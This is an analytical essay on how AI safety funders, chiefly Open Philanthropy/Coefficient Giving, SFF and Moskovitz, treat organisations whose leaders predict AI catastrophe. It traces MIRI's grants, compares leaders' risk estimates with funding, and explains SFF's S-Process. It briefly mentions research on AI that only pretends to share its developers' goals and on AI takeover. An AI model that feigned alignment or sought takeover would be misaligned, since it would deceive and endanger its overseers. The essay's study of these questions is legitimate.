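The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so MIRI is the clearest test of whether Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, avoids people who predict disaster. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI nearly $15 million between 2016 and 2020 and explained the early grants at unusual length, but then seems to have stopped. In early 2026 Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of those grants, gave MIRI $10 million.

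### Karnofsky's objections

In 2012 MIRI was called the Singularity Institute. It wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals acceptable to people, which it called making the AI "Friendly". People kept asking Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell at the time, to evaluate the institute. He explained in a post why GiveWell would not recommend it (Karnofsky, 2012).

Karnofsky disagreed with MIRI partly about the danger. MIRI's work mattered most if AI suddenly leapt far beyond human intelligence, which he thought unlikely. But in one respect he was more pessimistic than MIRI. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked MIRI's argument that its AI was Friendly, he put the chance of disaster from switching it on above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred AI that worked like Google Maps, which finds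 and displays the best route but leaves the driving to a person. He thought MIRI had ignored this option, and that its work would most likely have no effect but was more likely to increase the risk than to reduce it.

Karnofsky's other complaints were that MIRI argued badly, had few impressive endorsements, avoided tests of its own performance and believed without justification that it was more rational than others. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time and later joined Open Philanthropy, read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct or ones that MIRI had not yet answered clearly in writing.

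Some of MIRI's supporters argued that it deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. Karnofsky rejected this argument and pointed out that MIRI's most prominent people did too. He already considered existential risk a promising cause, but suggested that donors who cared about it save their money for later rather than give it to MIRI, the best-known group working on the problem.

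### $500,000, with "strong reservations"

Four years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant so far. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

To decide on a grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Most of them concerned "logical uncertainty", the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that are too hard to check. (Before anyone calculates a very distant digit of pi, for example, it seems reasonable to give even odds that the digit is odd.) Four technical advisers and eight outside computer scientists reviewed the work. One of the advisers was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. A programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand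 MIRI's research agenda, and then the staff and advisers discussed it for a whole day.

The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's models. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion.

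Open Philanthropy still had several reasons to make a grant. Very few people were qualified to judge the research, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about it. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right goals long before most people had heard of it. A grant might also draw more researchers into the field. Finally, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's senior staff deserved some payment for the large amount of time they had put into the review.

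MIRI's pessimism also counted in its favour. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote publicly that MIRI assigned "an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents" and that it doubted anyone could easily make AI safe. They thought the field would probably benefit from having some people concentrate on how the standard approaches could go wrong.

Open Philanthropy's staff counted MIRI's manner against it, writing that it often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". They believed this had led some mainstream researchers to dismiss the problem, or to avoid working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Reputation therefore mattered to Open Philanthropy even then, although the staff worried more about the field's reputation than their own. They objected to how MIRI communicated rather than to its probability of disaster, though it is hard to predict extinction diplomatically.

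Open Philanthropy's staff felt they could defend giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They picked the figure they thought would "most accurately signal our attitude". The grant was therefore partly a message to other donors about how much Open Philanthropy valued MIRI, and it was not larger mainly because the staff had a low opinion of MIRI's research.

### Larger grants and shorter explanations

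In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two and a half times as much per year as its $500,000 grant in 2016. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, later published the Future Fund's 15% estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI if artificial general intelligence is developed.

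Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives, as one of two main reasons for the increase, an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for handling logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI. It remained sceptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions, but the review gave it a firmer basis for thinking that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

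Open Philanthropy had also made more grants to other AI safety groups, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI. This worry eased even though MIRI hadn't become any less alarmed. A funder with fifty AI grantees can more easily say that it supports a range of opinions than a funder with only one, which has to answer for everything that grantee says. If so, controversial groups should find it easier to get money as a funder's portfolio grows.

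Open Philanthropy's explanations then became much shorter. In 2019 it gave $2,652,500 over two years, including a top-up that November, and in 2020 it gave $7,703,750 over two years. Both times, it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The published reasons don't explain why the 2020 grant was almost three times as large as the one before.

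According to MIRI (2020), the new grant and the remainder of the previous one would cover roughly 60% of its expected spending in 2020 and 2021. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was supposed to contribute about $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, but other funders covered his share, so MIRI received the same amount.

In four years, Open Philanthropy went from paying about a quarter of MIRI's budget to paying more than half. Its staff knew throughout that MIRI was unusually pessimistic. But MIRI was also fairly quiet in those years, and in 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping most of its research private by default, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The grants are good evidence that a high risk estimate didn't disqualify a research institute from funding. They are much weaker evidence of how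 Open Philanthropy would have treated an institute that focused on telling journalists that everyone was going to die.

### After 2020

MIRI has since become that kind of institute:

| Year | What MIRI said or did | Main funding news |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Researched the theory of safe AI, while expecting that it would be very hard to achieve | $500,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Continued that research | $3.75m from Open Philanthropy over three years |
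| 2018 | Began keeping most research private | $150,000 from Open Philanthropy to help programmers move into AI safety |
| 2019 | Continued its private research | $2.65m from Open Philanthropy over two years |
| 2020 | Started scaling back its research late in the year | $7.7m from Open Philanthropy over two years |
| 2021 | Reconsidered its strategy | $15.6m and $4.4m in cryptocurrency |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | No public appeal |
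| 2023 | Yudkowsky called publicly for a halt, and MIRI began to shift towards policy and public warnings | No public appeal |
| 2024 | Called extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspend frontier AI research | No public appeal; $16m in reserve |
| 2025 | Published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | $1.6m in matching money from SFF |
| 2026 | Continued to warn of extinction | $10m from Moskovitz and $2.9m from an anonymous donor |

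The 2020 grant appears to be Open Philanthropy's last to MIRI. By July 2022 the total was just over $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, which matches the sum of the five grants in the table. MIRI's donor list, *Top Contributors*, gives a total of $15.9 million as of April 2026. The extra $1.2 million could conceivably include a later grant, but there are more ordinary explanations. MIRI's totals include matching money that a donor's gifts attracted, and Open Philanthropy also sent at least $150,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a separate research project.

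MIRI received two cryptocurrency gifts in May 2021. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes the larger one, from an anonymous investor, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest became available in 2025. Buterin gave another $4.4 million in the same week. Together, the gifts exceeded what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in five years and were enough to run MIRI for about three years at its usual rate of spending.

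### Why the grants stopped

Open Philanthropy's last grant to MIRI covered 2020 and 2021, so a renewal would have been due around the start of 2022. By then MIRI had plenty of money, its research was in trouble, and it was about to become much more outspoken.

MIRI's research is the most obvious explanation for the lapse of its Open Philanthropy grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy warned that it probably wouldn't keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the work. MIRI then bet heavily on an ambitious project in 2020 and 2021. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee says the project came to "(essentially) nothing", but still thinks it was the right bet. Meanwhile, deep learning had made rapid progress, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had said MIRI's approach would be especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative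 AI soon. A funder could therefore have fully agreed with Yudkowsky's warnings and still let the grant lapse.

MIRI didn't ask for more because it had enough in reserve. It tries to keep two years of expenses on hand. Soares told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that with such a cushion and a budget of $3–4 million, he would spend no additional time on fundraising. MIRI planned a fundraiser for 2024, but it had $16 million, enough for just over two years, and published an update instead (MIRI 2024). A year later it expected to have only $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it appealed to the public (MIRI 2025).

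Neither of those updates mentions a funder turning MIRI down, but MIRI's full reserves explain its own behaviour better than they explain Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy usually approaches grantees first, and it funded MIRI in 2016 even though MIRI already had more than a year's spending in reserve.

MIRI's growing pessimism fits the timing less well. "AGI Ruin" appeared in 2022, after the last grant had run out, and the public calls for a halt came a year later. Habryka dates Open Philanthropy's strictest concern for its donor's reputation to mid-2023 or early 2024, at least 18 months after a renewal would have been due. That concern could have discouraged later grants to MIRI, but it poorly explains why Open Philanthropy gave none in 2022.

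Still, the order of events doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy stopped funding MIRI because it was tired of MIRI's pessimism or because it had lost faith in the research. Its staff had talked to MIRI for years and would probably have noticed the pessimism before the public did. More importantly, the pessimism was tied to the failure of the research. MIRI says it turned to policymakers and the public because it had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. Either motive would therefore have led a funder to stop at about the same time.

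MIRI's history doesn't separate the effect of its public pessimism on funding from the effect of its research failing. MIRI never became more outspoken while its research was going well and its reserves were low, nor did its research fail while it stayed quiet. By the time it needed money again, it was also raising funds for different work, communications and policy. It said in 2024 that it didn't know how many of its 2019 research funders would support this work. It thought the new strategy might even be easier to fund, since more people had heard about extinction from AI and the argument was simpler than the mathematics had been.

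A grantmaker might also be reluctant to fund MIRI because of how it justifies its spending, regardless of its risk estimates. When a reader of the 2025 appeal asked for a list of projects, their costs and their results, the MIRI employee answered that MIRI wanted to try many unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively. The employee added that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should send MIRI less money. The answer was honest, but it would count against MIRI with a funder that scores applicants on track record and cost-effectiveness.

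MIRI's income doesn't suggest that more alarming messages brought in more money. The large gifts it announced in 2020 and 2021 came to about $28 million. Its 2025 appeal and the two gifts that followed brought in about $16 million, although MIRI was by then far better known and its message far blunter. Cryptocurrency prices probably mattered more than the message. Buterin and the anonymous investor had both given in 2017, during an earlier boom, and MIRI thinks a weak market in late 2025 may have reduced giving by such donors.

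SFF is the exception among MIRI's older funders. Its $1.6 million match in 2025 was nearly twice the total it had given MIRI by July 2022. So at least one established funder became more generous after MIRI's research shrank and its warnings grew louder.

### Moskovitz's $10 million

MIRI's public appeal fell well short of its $6 million target. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to make up the difference. Shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than Open Philanthropy had ever given MIRI in one grant. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's reserves had roughly tripled.

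MIRI doesn't say why Moskovitz made the gift or whether Coefficient Giving recommended it. The most likely explanation is that he gave the money personally. MIRI names him as the donor and thanks SFF's team for the matching grant, but doesn't mention Coefficient or Good Ventures. The April 2026 list of donors also suggests a personal gift, since the total for Open Philanthropy is far too small to include another $10 million. But Moskovitz isn't listed under his own name either, so MIRI may have left the gift out. If he did give the money personally, the gift shows what the main donor was willing to support, but not what Coefficient's grantmakers would have chosen.

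Moskovitz's funding of MIRI is still hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that his dislike of "weird" projects kept pessimists from getting his money. MIRI had just published a bestseller whose title predicted human extinction, and had defended that prediction on many programmes. A donor who cared above all about avoiding comparisons to the Terminator would have chosen a different organisation.

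He may have cared about them less than he used to. By 2026 the subject had become more respectable, and he has since said publicly that the leading AI companies should slow down. Giving in his own name could also have been a way to support MIRI without risking Coefficient's reputation. And $10 million was not a large sum for him, since he put nearly three times as much into SFF's 2026 round.

The gift shows that a near-certain prediction of disaster did not make an organisation permanently unacceptable to Moskovitz. MIRI's high estimate may not be why he gave the money, though. He may have valued the book's success, MIRI's work on international agreements, or the chance to fill a gap left by other donors. The gift also doesn't explain why the earlier grants ended, because he was paying for a different kind of work, four years after a renewal would have been due.

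### Refusing a forecast or refusing a protest

MIRI began as a research institute and later took up campaigning. Other groups that people call doomers were founded as research organisations, campaign groups or businesses.

Conjecture, an AI company in London, began with money from investors. They hope to earn a return, so their support is weak evidence about what philanthropists reward. Connor Leahy, one of Conjecture's founders, argued for a global halt to the AI race alongside Soares in the podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (2025). The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that writes detailed forecasts, most famously the scenario "AI 2027". Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told The New York Times in 2024 that AI had a 70% chance of destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. ControlAI tries to persuade politicians to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI and its American counterpart, PauseAI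 US, organise protests and ask supporters to lobby for a pause.

A person doesn't need to put the chance of extinction above 50% to join one of those protests. A 10% chance would be enough for many people, and Rosenfeld wants a slowdown although his own estimate is below 50%.

Funders have good reasons to avoid groups that protest or campaign for a ban, however high or low their leaders think the risk is. American tax law penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, which makes a campaign for a ban awkward to support. A funder may worry that a protest will turn violent, or that AI companies will stop talking to its other grantees. It may also think that governments won't agree to a ban, an objection that would apply equally to a campaigner who put the risk at 5%.

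The AI Futures Project is a cleaner test, because funders already pay for forecasting. If a funder supported Kokotajlo's forecasts but turned down PauseAI, it would evidently tolerate a 70% estimate, and its objection would probably be to the protests. If it turned down Kokotajlo too, while paying for less pessimistic forecasters with no better record, pessimism would be a much more likely explanation. The stated reason for a rejection wouldn't always help, since a grantmaker who found a 70% estimate embarrassing could say that the project wasn't a good fit.

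MIRI's history offers a rough way to separate the effect of its pessimism on funding from the effect of its tactics. Its leaders expected disaster both when they were proving theorems and when they were talking to members of Congress, although they became more certain over time. Open Philanthropy funded the mathematical work. If Coefficient has avoided MIRI since then, the change of tactic is at least as plausible a reason as the change in certainty. But Moskovitz gave the $10 million a few months after MIRI published a draft of an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, so the call for a ban didn't put him off.

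## Funding of the best-supported organisations, compared by their leaders' estimates

Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, a month after it launched (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). That is nearly eleven times as much as Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in five years. If the largest funder prefers a certain kind of risk estimate, the leaders of the organisations it has given the most money ought to hold estimates of that kind. This is difficult to check because only some of those leaders have known numerical estimates.

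### What the money was for

Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and hopes to use both mathematical theory and experiments. Most of its founders came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, another research group. At its launch, Resolution wanted to raise an initial $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Coefficient Giving awarded it $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs.

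Much of the cost comes from Resolution's plan to have AI models do a large share of the research, which means paying for a great deal of model use. It also pays well above the usual nonprofit salary because AI companies want the same people. A group with the same worries that worked only with pencil and paper would have needed far less money.

Redwood Research has been a grantee for longer. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.42 million in 2021, $10.7 million in August 2022 and $5.3 million in June 2023, each time for general support. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving gave it $36,566,000 in November 2025 for work on keeping untrustworthy AI from doing harm and on AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The grant of more than $70 million over two years followed in 2026 to help Redwood expand. These grants total at least $132 million. Coefficient Giving said it made the latest one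 because of Redwood's record of starting important lines of research.

Epoch AI's $68 million is easier to trace because Epoch publishes its donations. *Our Funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. That is a third of $68 million, so it is probably the first of three yearly payments. Coefficient's earlier grants to Epoch, starting in June 2022, total about $25 million. The main grant in 2025 was $8.5 million, so Epoch's yearly funding has nearly tripled. Coefficient's whole budget for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grew by about the same factor between 2025 and 2026.

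Coefficient approved the first $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days. That left little time to investigate, but Coefficient could quickly verify that Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

### One director, two institutes

Policy grants show most clearly how much a funder can commit on the strength of one person. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched in 2019 with $55 million, intended to cover five years. Its first head was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET planned to offer nonpartisan technical analysis, according to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It received another $8 million in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further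 $38.9 million over three years, though CSET puts that round at $42 million.

Matheny later became president of RAND, and Open Philanthropy's money followed him. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. The reason, in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, was that the team had been impressed with his past work on technology and security. Good Ventures lists four more gifts on the same terms by May 2025, worth $21.5 million. (Politico's figure of $15.5 million for spring 2023 presumably includes separate money for biosecurity.)

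Open Philanthropy gave $63 million to CSET while Matheny ran it and $27 million to RAND for him to allocate. He spent some of the RAND money on a China research centre and on RAND's graduate school. These choices are easier to explain if the funder trusted his judgement and wanted him to have a budget than if it aimed to spread alarm about AI.

RAND also received $10 million for AI evaluation and testing in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026).

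### METR's other donors

METR's funding seems to differ from that of the other organisations here in that its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, in which several donors jointly fund ambitious projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts the total at about $38 million for a collaboration with RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

METR now thanks a long list of individuals, foundations and pooled funds. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures is on it, although Bass named METR among the organisations that Good Ventures funds. The list ends with "many others", so either could still be a donor. Moskovitz's money could also reach METR indirectly, since he is now one of SFF's donors and METR has received grants that SFF recommended.

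METR takes no money from AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once said that it would accept donations from some of their employees, but it now refuses donations from employees of the leading companies. This makes hiring harder. Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR competes with those companies for staff, and that the money it can raise limits whom it can hire.

### The table

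People who have led two smaller grantees have also given estimates. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on alignment, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, according to Longterm Wiki. Ben Garfinkel, who later became director of the research institute GovAI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at between 0.1% and 1%.

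| Organisation | Leader's published estimate | From Coefficient Giving | From others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | | $160m, including $52m with conditions | None at the start |
| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris, 2026: about 35% that AI takes over within ten years | At least $132m since 2021 | |
| CSET | | About $102m, 2019–2021 | At least $0.3m |
| Epoch AI | | About $93m since 2022, counting all of the latest $68m | About $2.2m in listed gifts, plus paid contracts |
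| RAND | | At least $37m since 2023, leaving out biosecurity | Probably most of the other $21m from the Audacious Project |
| Tsimerman's institute | | $10m | |
| METR | | | About $17m from the Audacious Project, plus many other donors |
| Alignment Research Center | Paul Christiano, 2023: 22% that AI takes over; no date | At least $1.25m | |
| GovAI | Ben Garfinkel, 2020: 0.1–1% that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century | At least $0.6m | |

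An empty cell in the second column means that the table has no figure for that leader, not that the leader thinks the risk is low. Matheny or Tsimerman may well have given a probability in a talk or an interview. An empty cell in the money columns means that the amount is unknown, not zero.

The table omits the Center for AI Safety, a well-known research and advocacy nonprofit, because there is no reliable total for its grants and no dated estimate from its director, Dan Hendrycks. If his estimate turned out to be well above 50% and the centre had received tens of millions from Coefficient, that would be stronger evidence against the moderation view than anything in the table.

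Some leaders whose estimates are missing have mentioned percentages that could easily be mistaken for them. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research, spoke to 80,000 Hours for nearly two hours in 2026 without giving an overall probability of catastrophe. Near the end he mentioned a 20% chance that a model takes over the world, but he had made the number up to illustrate that developers can recover from building a weak model but not from a takeover. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% risk of takeover would be too much to impose on the world to get the benefits of AI sooner. The 1% reflects her view of how much risk is acceptable, and her estimate of the actual risk could be far higher.

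### Redwood and Resolution

Shlegeris is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that Coefficient avoids people with alarming estimates. His organisation, Redwood, is among the best-funded in the field, yet he puts the risk at 35% over ten years. That is more than twice Beckstead's 15% and higher than the median of 25% among the leaders at the February 2026 summit, who were estimating the risk up to 2100. His estimate for the whole century must be at least 35% and is presumably higher. He also expects a takeover to kill a great many people.

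His 35% estimate is within the range of opinion at the funder, since estimates from Open Philanthropy's 2023 panel ran up to 50%. His case therefore doesn't show how Coefficient would treat Redwood if its leader said 90%. Coefficient also awarded the $36 million before he wrote down the 35% in 2026, so its staff can't have been reacting to that statement, though they may have known his opinion from earlier conversations.

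Redwood's funding history doesn't fit the opposite theory much better. Its grants halved between 2022 and 2023, then grew about sevenfold by November 2025. For its leader's risk estimate to explain this, the estimate would have had to fall sharply and then rise steeply. Changes in Redwood's research and in Coefficient's budget are more likely explanations.

Irving gave no number, but he sounded worried. In the scenario he considers most likely, superintelligence arrives within two or three years, and he thinks the AI companies' plans for controlling it could work but look "very dicey". Asked when the right time to slow down would be, he answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would probably show that the right time had already passed. He said this at about the time Coefficient was deciding on the $160 million.

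Resolution had also warned that it might bring bad news. Its launch post gave "We might need to yell" as a reason for staying outside the AI companies, in case its research found only obstacles. Irving has since said that he would rather publish obstacles and successes all along than wait until the end to raise the alarm. Funding Resolution would have been a large risk for a funder that mainly wanted reassuring grantees. But if Resolution does raise the alarm, it will probably do so with theorems and experiments, which a cautious donor can defend more easily than a prediction on television.

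### Paying for measurement

Epoch publishes data on AI progress, builds tests for AI models and studies the economics of AI. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and the organisation is officially neutral and doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and governments, and says some of its projects may speed up AI development.

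Coefficient would want Epoch's data even if progress stalled, so its support for Epoch does not seem to depend on alarm, although Epoch's charts of rapid progress may alarm people. Epoch's work is valuable because it is accurate, and a director famous for predicting doom, or for ridiculing it, would make the numbers less useful to a government that wants to trust them.

CSET's promise of nonpartisan analysis gives its leaders a similar reason to keep quiet about their estimates. If they do, CSET's funding could reflect a preference for moderate grantees, but a funder that simply wanted analysis would also end up with quiet grantees.

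### Why the table can't carry a correlation

Only three rows have both an estimate and a sum from Coefficient. In those rows, the sum rises with the estimate, from GovAI to the Alignment Research Center to Redwood, but three organisations in random order would line up that way one time in six. The two smaller sums are also single grants, not totals. GovAI received at least three grants in October and November 2024 alone, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*, so full totals might change the order.

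Adding MIRI reverses the pattern at the highest estimates, because its leaders are nearly certain of disaster and it received about a ninth as much as Redwood. Most of that gap comes from timing. MIRI's last grant from Open Philanthropy, in 2020, was $7.7 million, and Redwood's first grants, in 2021, totalled $9.4 million, so the two received similar amounts in the only period when they can be compared. Redwood received most of its money in 2025 and 2026, when the budget was far larger and MIRI had moved on to different work.

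Differing definitions make the comparison as unreliable as the small numbers do. Shlegeris mostly agrees with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a longtime colleague at Redwood, that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Multiplying that by his 35% estimate for takeover gives roughly 9% for extinction, so the table could fairly list him at either figure. The 22% from Christiano, the Alignment Research Center's founder, also refers to takeover. AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence* records that Hilton, his colleague there, put extinction from AI by 2100 at 1–10%. Shlegeris therefore looks more worried than Christiano about takeover, but about as worried as Hilton about extinction.

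The organisations differ greatly in ways that affect their funding, whatever their leaders believe about risk. Suppose two groups each employ ten researchers at $300,000 a year, and one also needs $5 million of computing a year. That group costs $8 million a year, while the other costs $3 million. RAND is decades old and had other income long before Open Philanthropy existed, while Resolution began with a single funder. An analyst could try to adjust for computing, age, staff numbers and subject, but nine organisations are too few for that many adjustments.

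A worse problem, which more data of the same kind wouldn't fix, is that most of these organisations are in the table because they received a lot of money. If Coefficient had turned down twenty good applicants for estimating the risk at 80%, or at 2%, the table would look the same. It also omits some large grantees. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) reports that it received $28.7 million from Coefficient that September. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists more than $15 million from Coefficient in the same year.

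Funding may also affect which estimates become public. Interviewers are more likely to ask the head of a $160 million organisation for an estimate than the head of a three-person one, but a leader with eighty employees to pay may be more careful about answering.

### Which view the table fits

If funders reward high risk estimates, then among groups doing similar work, those whose leaders give the highest estimates should receive the most money. Redwood is the best example of this pattern, and Resolution might be another if Irving gave an estimate. CSET, Epoch and RAND fit the pattern poorly. Together they received about $232 million, and the funder's published reasons don't suggest that a high risk estimate helped them get it.

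If funders choose grants based on the project and the people, there should be no steady relationship between leaders' estimates and funding. Large grants should go to people with strong records and to expensive work. The table fits this view best. Coefficient tied a third of Resolution's grant to hiring and computing, Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend $27 million, and Epoch got more money because it planned to do more work. But this prediction is also the easiest to satisfy, because six of the nine estimates are missing and the table would show no steady relationship whatever the funders had done. The published reasons for the grants are better evidence than the missing estimates, though the funder wrote most of those reasons.

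Redwood's funding contradicts the view that grantmakers reward moderate estimates, unless 35% counts as moderate. If that view were right, the money would go to leaders who give low estimates or none, and someone who says 35% would struggle to raise it. Among AI safety leaders, 35% is nearly moderate, but a 35% chance that AI takes over within ten years would sound extreme to most other people, and a funder worried about its reputation with officials and journalists has to care what those people think.

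A narrower version of the moderation view could still be true. Coefficient might accept high risk estimates from technical researchers, whom few journalists quote, but avoid them in groups that mainly talk to the public. Comparing Redwood and Resolution can't test this, because both are funded for research. A better test would compare two advocacy groups with similar staff, plans and records, one led by someone who publicly estimates the risk at 10% and the other by someone who says 60%.

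## How donors with different views of the risk divide the grantees

A group that one donor turns down can ask another. Suppose one donor prefers moderate claims, another prefers alarming ones, and each has $10 million to give. Someone who studied only one of them would conclude that grantmaking rewards moderate claims or alarming ones, depending on which donor they chose. But across both donors, a group's risk estimate might affect who funds it without changing how much it gets.

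Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the 2026 money, so the real donors are far from equal. Their views of the danger have also long differed. Campos and Schiff describe power shifting in 2015 and 2016 from the circle around MIRI towards people such as Karnofsky, Christiano and Amodei. The newcomers expected AI to improve more gradually and thought the technical problems were easier to solve. Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy became the field's main funder and had given it $330 million by 2023. Some of that went to MIRI, so the two camps never had entirely separate donors.

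### What each donor pays for

| Donor | What sets its grants apart |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving | Very large grants to research groups and think tanks; avoids some political and "weird" subjects |
| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | Mid-sized grants, often to groups that one evaluator likes much more than the others do |
| Future of Life Institute | Pays for its own campaigns to limit AI, and makes fairly few grants |
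| Long-Term Future Fund, until August 2026 | Small grants, many of them to individuals |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises donors independently of Coefficient, and can fill urgent gaps within days |
| Individual pessimists | Projects aimed directly at surviving superintelligence |

The Future of Life Institute has the most money relative to its grants. Its 2025 grants came to about 1% of the $665 million that Buterin gave it. The institute published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Its own campaigning probably matters more than any incentive its grants give other groups to sound alarmed.

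Individual donors can be much more selective. One grantmaker who distributes a private donor's money writes in *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* that they are unlikely to fund projects that miss the "core bottlenecks to survival" or training programmes that mostly supply staff to AI companies. The grantmaker can favor pessimists without asking for risk estimates, because someone who puts the risk at 2% is unlikely to propose a project that qualifies.

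### How SFF turns opinions into grants

SFF is the easiest donor to study because it publishes its method and a breakdown of its results. It calls the method the S-Process, with the S standing for "simulation". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* gives the outline, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, has described the details:

1. The donors agree on four to twelve recommenders, who evaluate the applications separately.
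2. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how valuable further money would be. In 2021 the curve had three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the decline in between.
3. The recommenders meet, argue and revise their curves. Someone with a conflict of interest can answer questions about a group but can't fund it.
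4. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs.
5. The software makes the recommenders take turns. Each gives $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar they value most, given what it has already received, until the money runs out.
6. The donor can adjust the results and has the final say.

To see what difference the turns make, imagine a round with three recommenders, who each have $100,000 to give. They score the first dollar to each applicant like this:

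| Applicant | Priya | Tom | Mei | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic institute | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Testing lab | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6.3 |
| Training programme | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.3 |

Every score falls in a straight line as the applicant receives money, reaching zero at $400,000. Priya gives all of her $100,000 to the institute, because even then her score for it is 7.5, still well above her score for the lab. Tom gives everything to the lab and Mei gives everything to the training programme, so each applicant ends up with $100,000.

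Suppose the same three people form a committee, average their scores and spend the $300,000 together. They start with the lab, then divide the money between the lab and the training programme as the scores fall. When the money runs out, the lab has about $171,000, the programme has about $129,000, and another dollar to either would score 3.6. The institute never scores above 3.3, so it gets nothing.

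Priya may like the institute because she shares its leaders' fears, or because she admires its research. The software would treat a group that thought AI was safe the same way if one recommender loved it. So the method favors applicants who divide opinion, and pessimists benefit if they have a recommender who strongly supports them and whom the donor trusts. If the donor gave Priya $200,000 and the other two $50,000 each, the institute would get $200,000.

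### What SFF funded in 2025

SFF's 2025 round had six recommenders on a main track and three each on a "Freedom" track, concerned with concentrations of power, and a "Fairness" track, concerned with who benefits from AI. SFF also created a simulated recommender by averaging everyone's curves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much each of them directed to each group. These are some of the larger recommendations, in thousands of dollars:

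| Group | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 | 2,035 |
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
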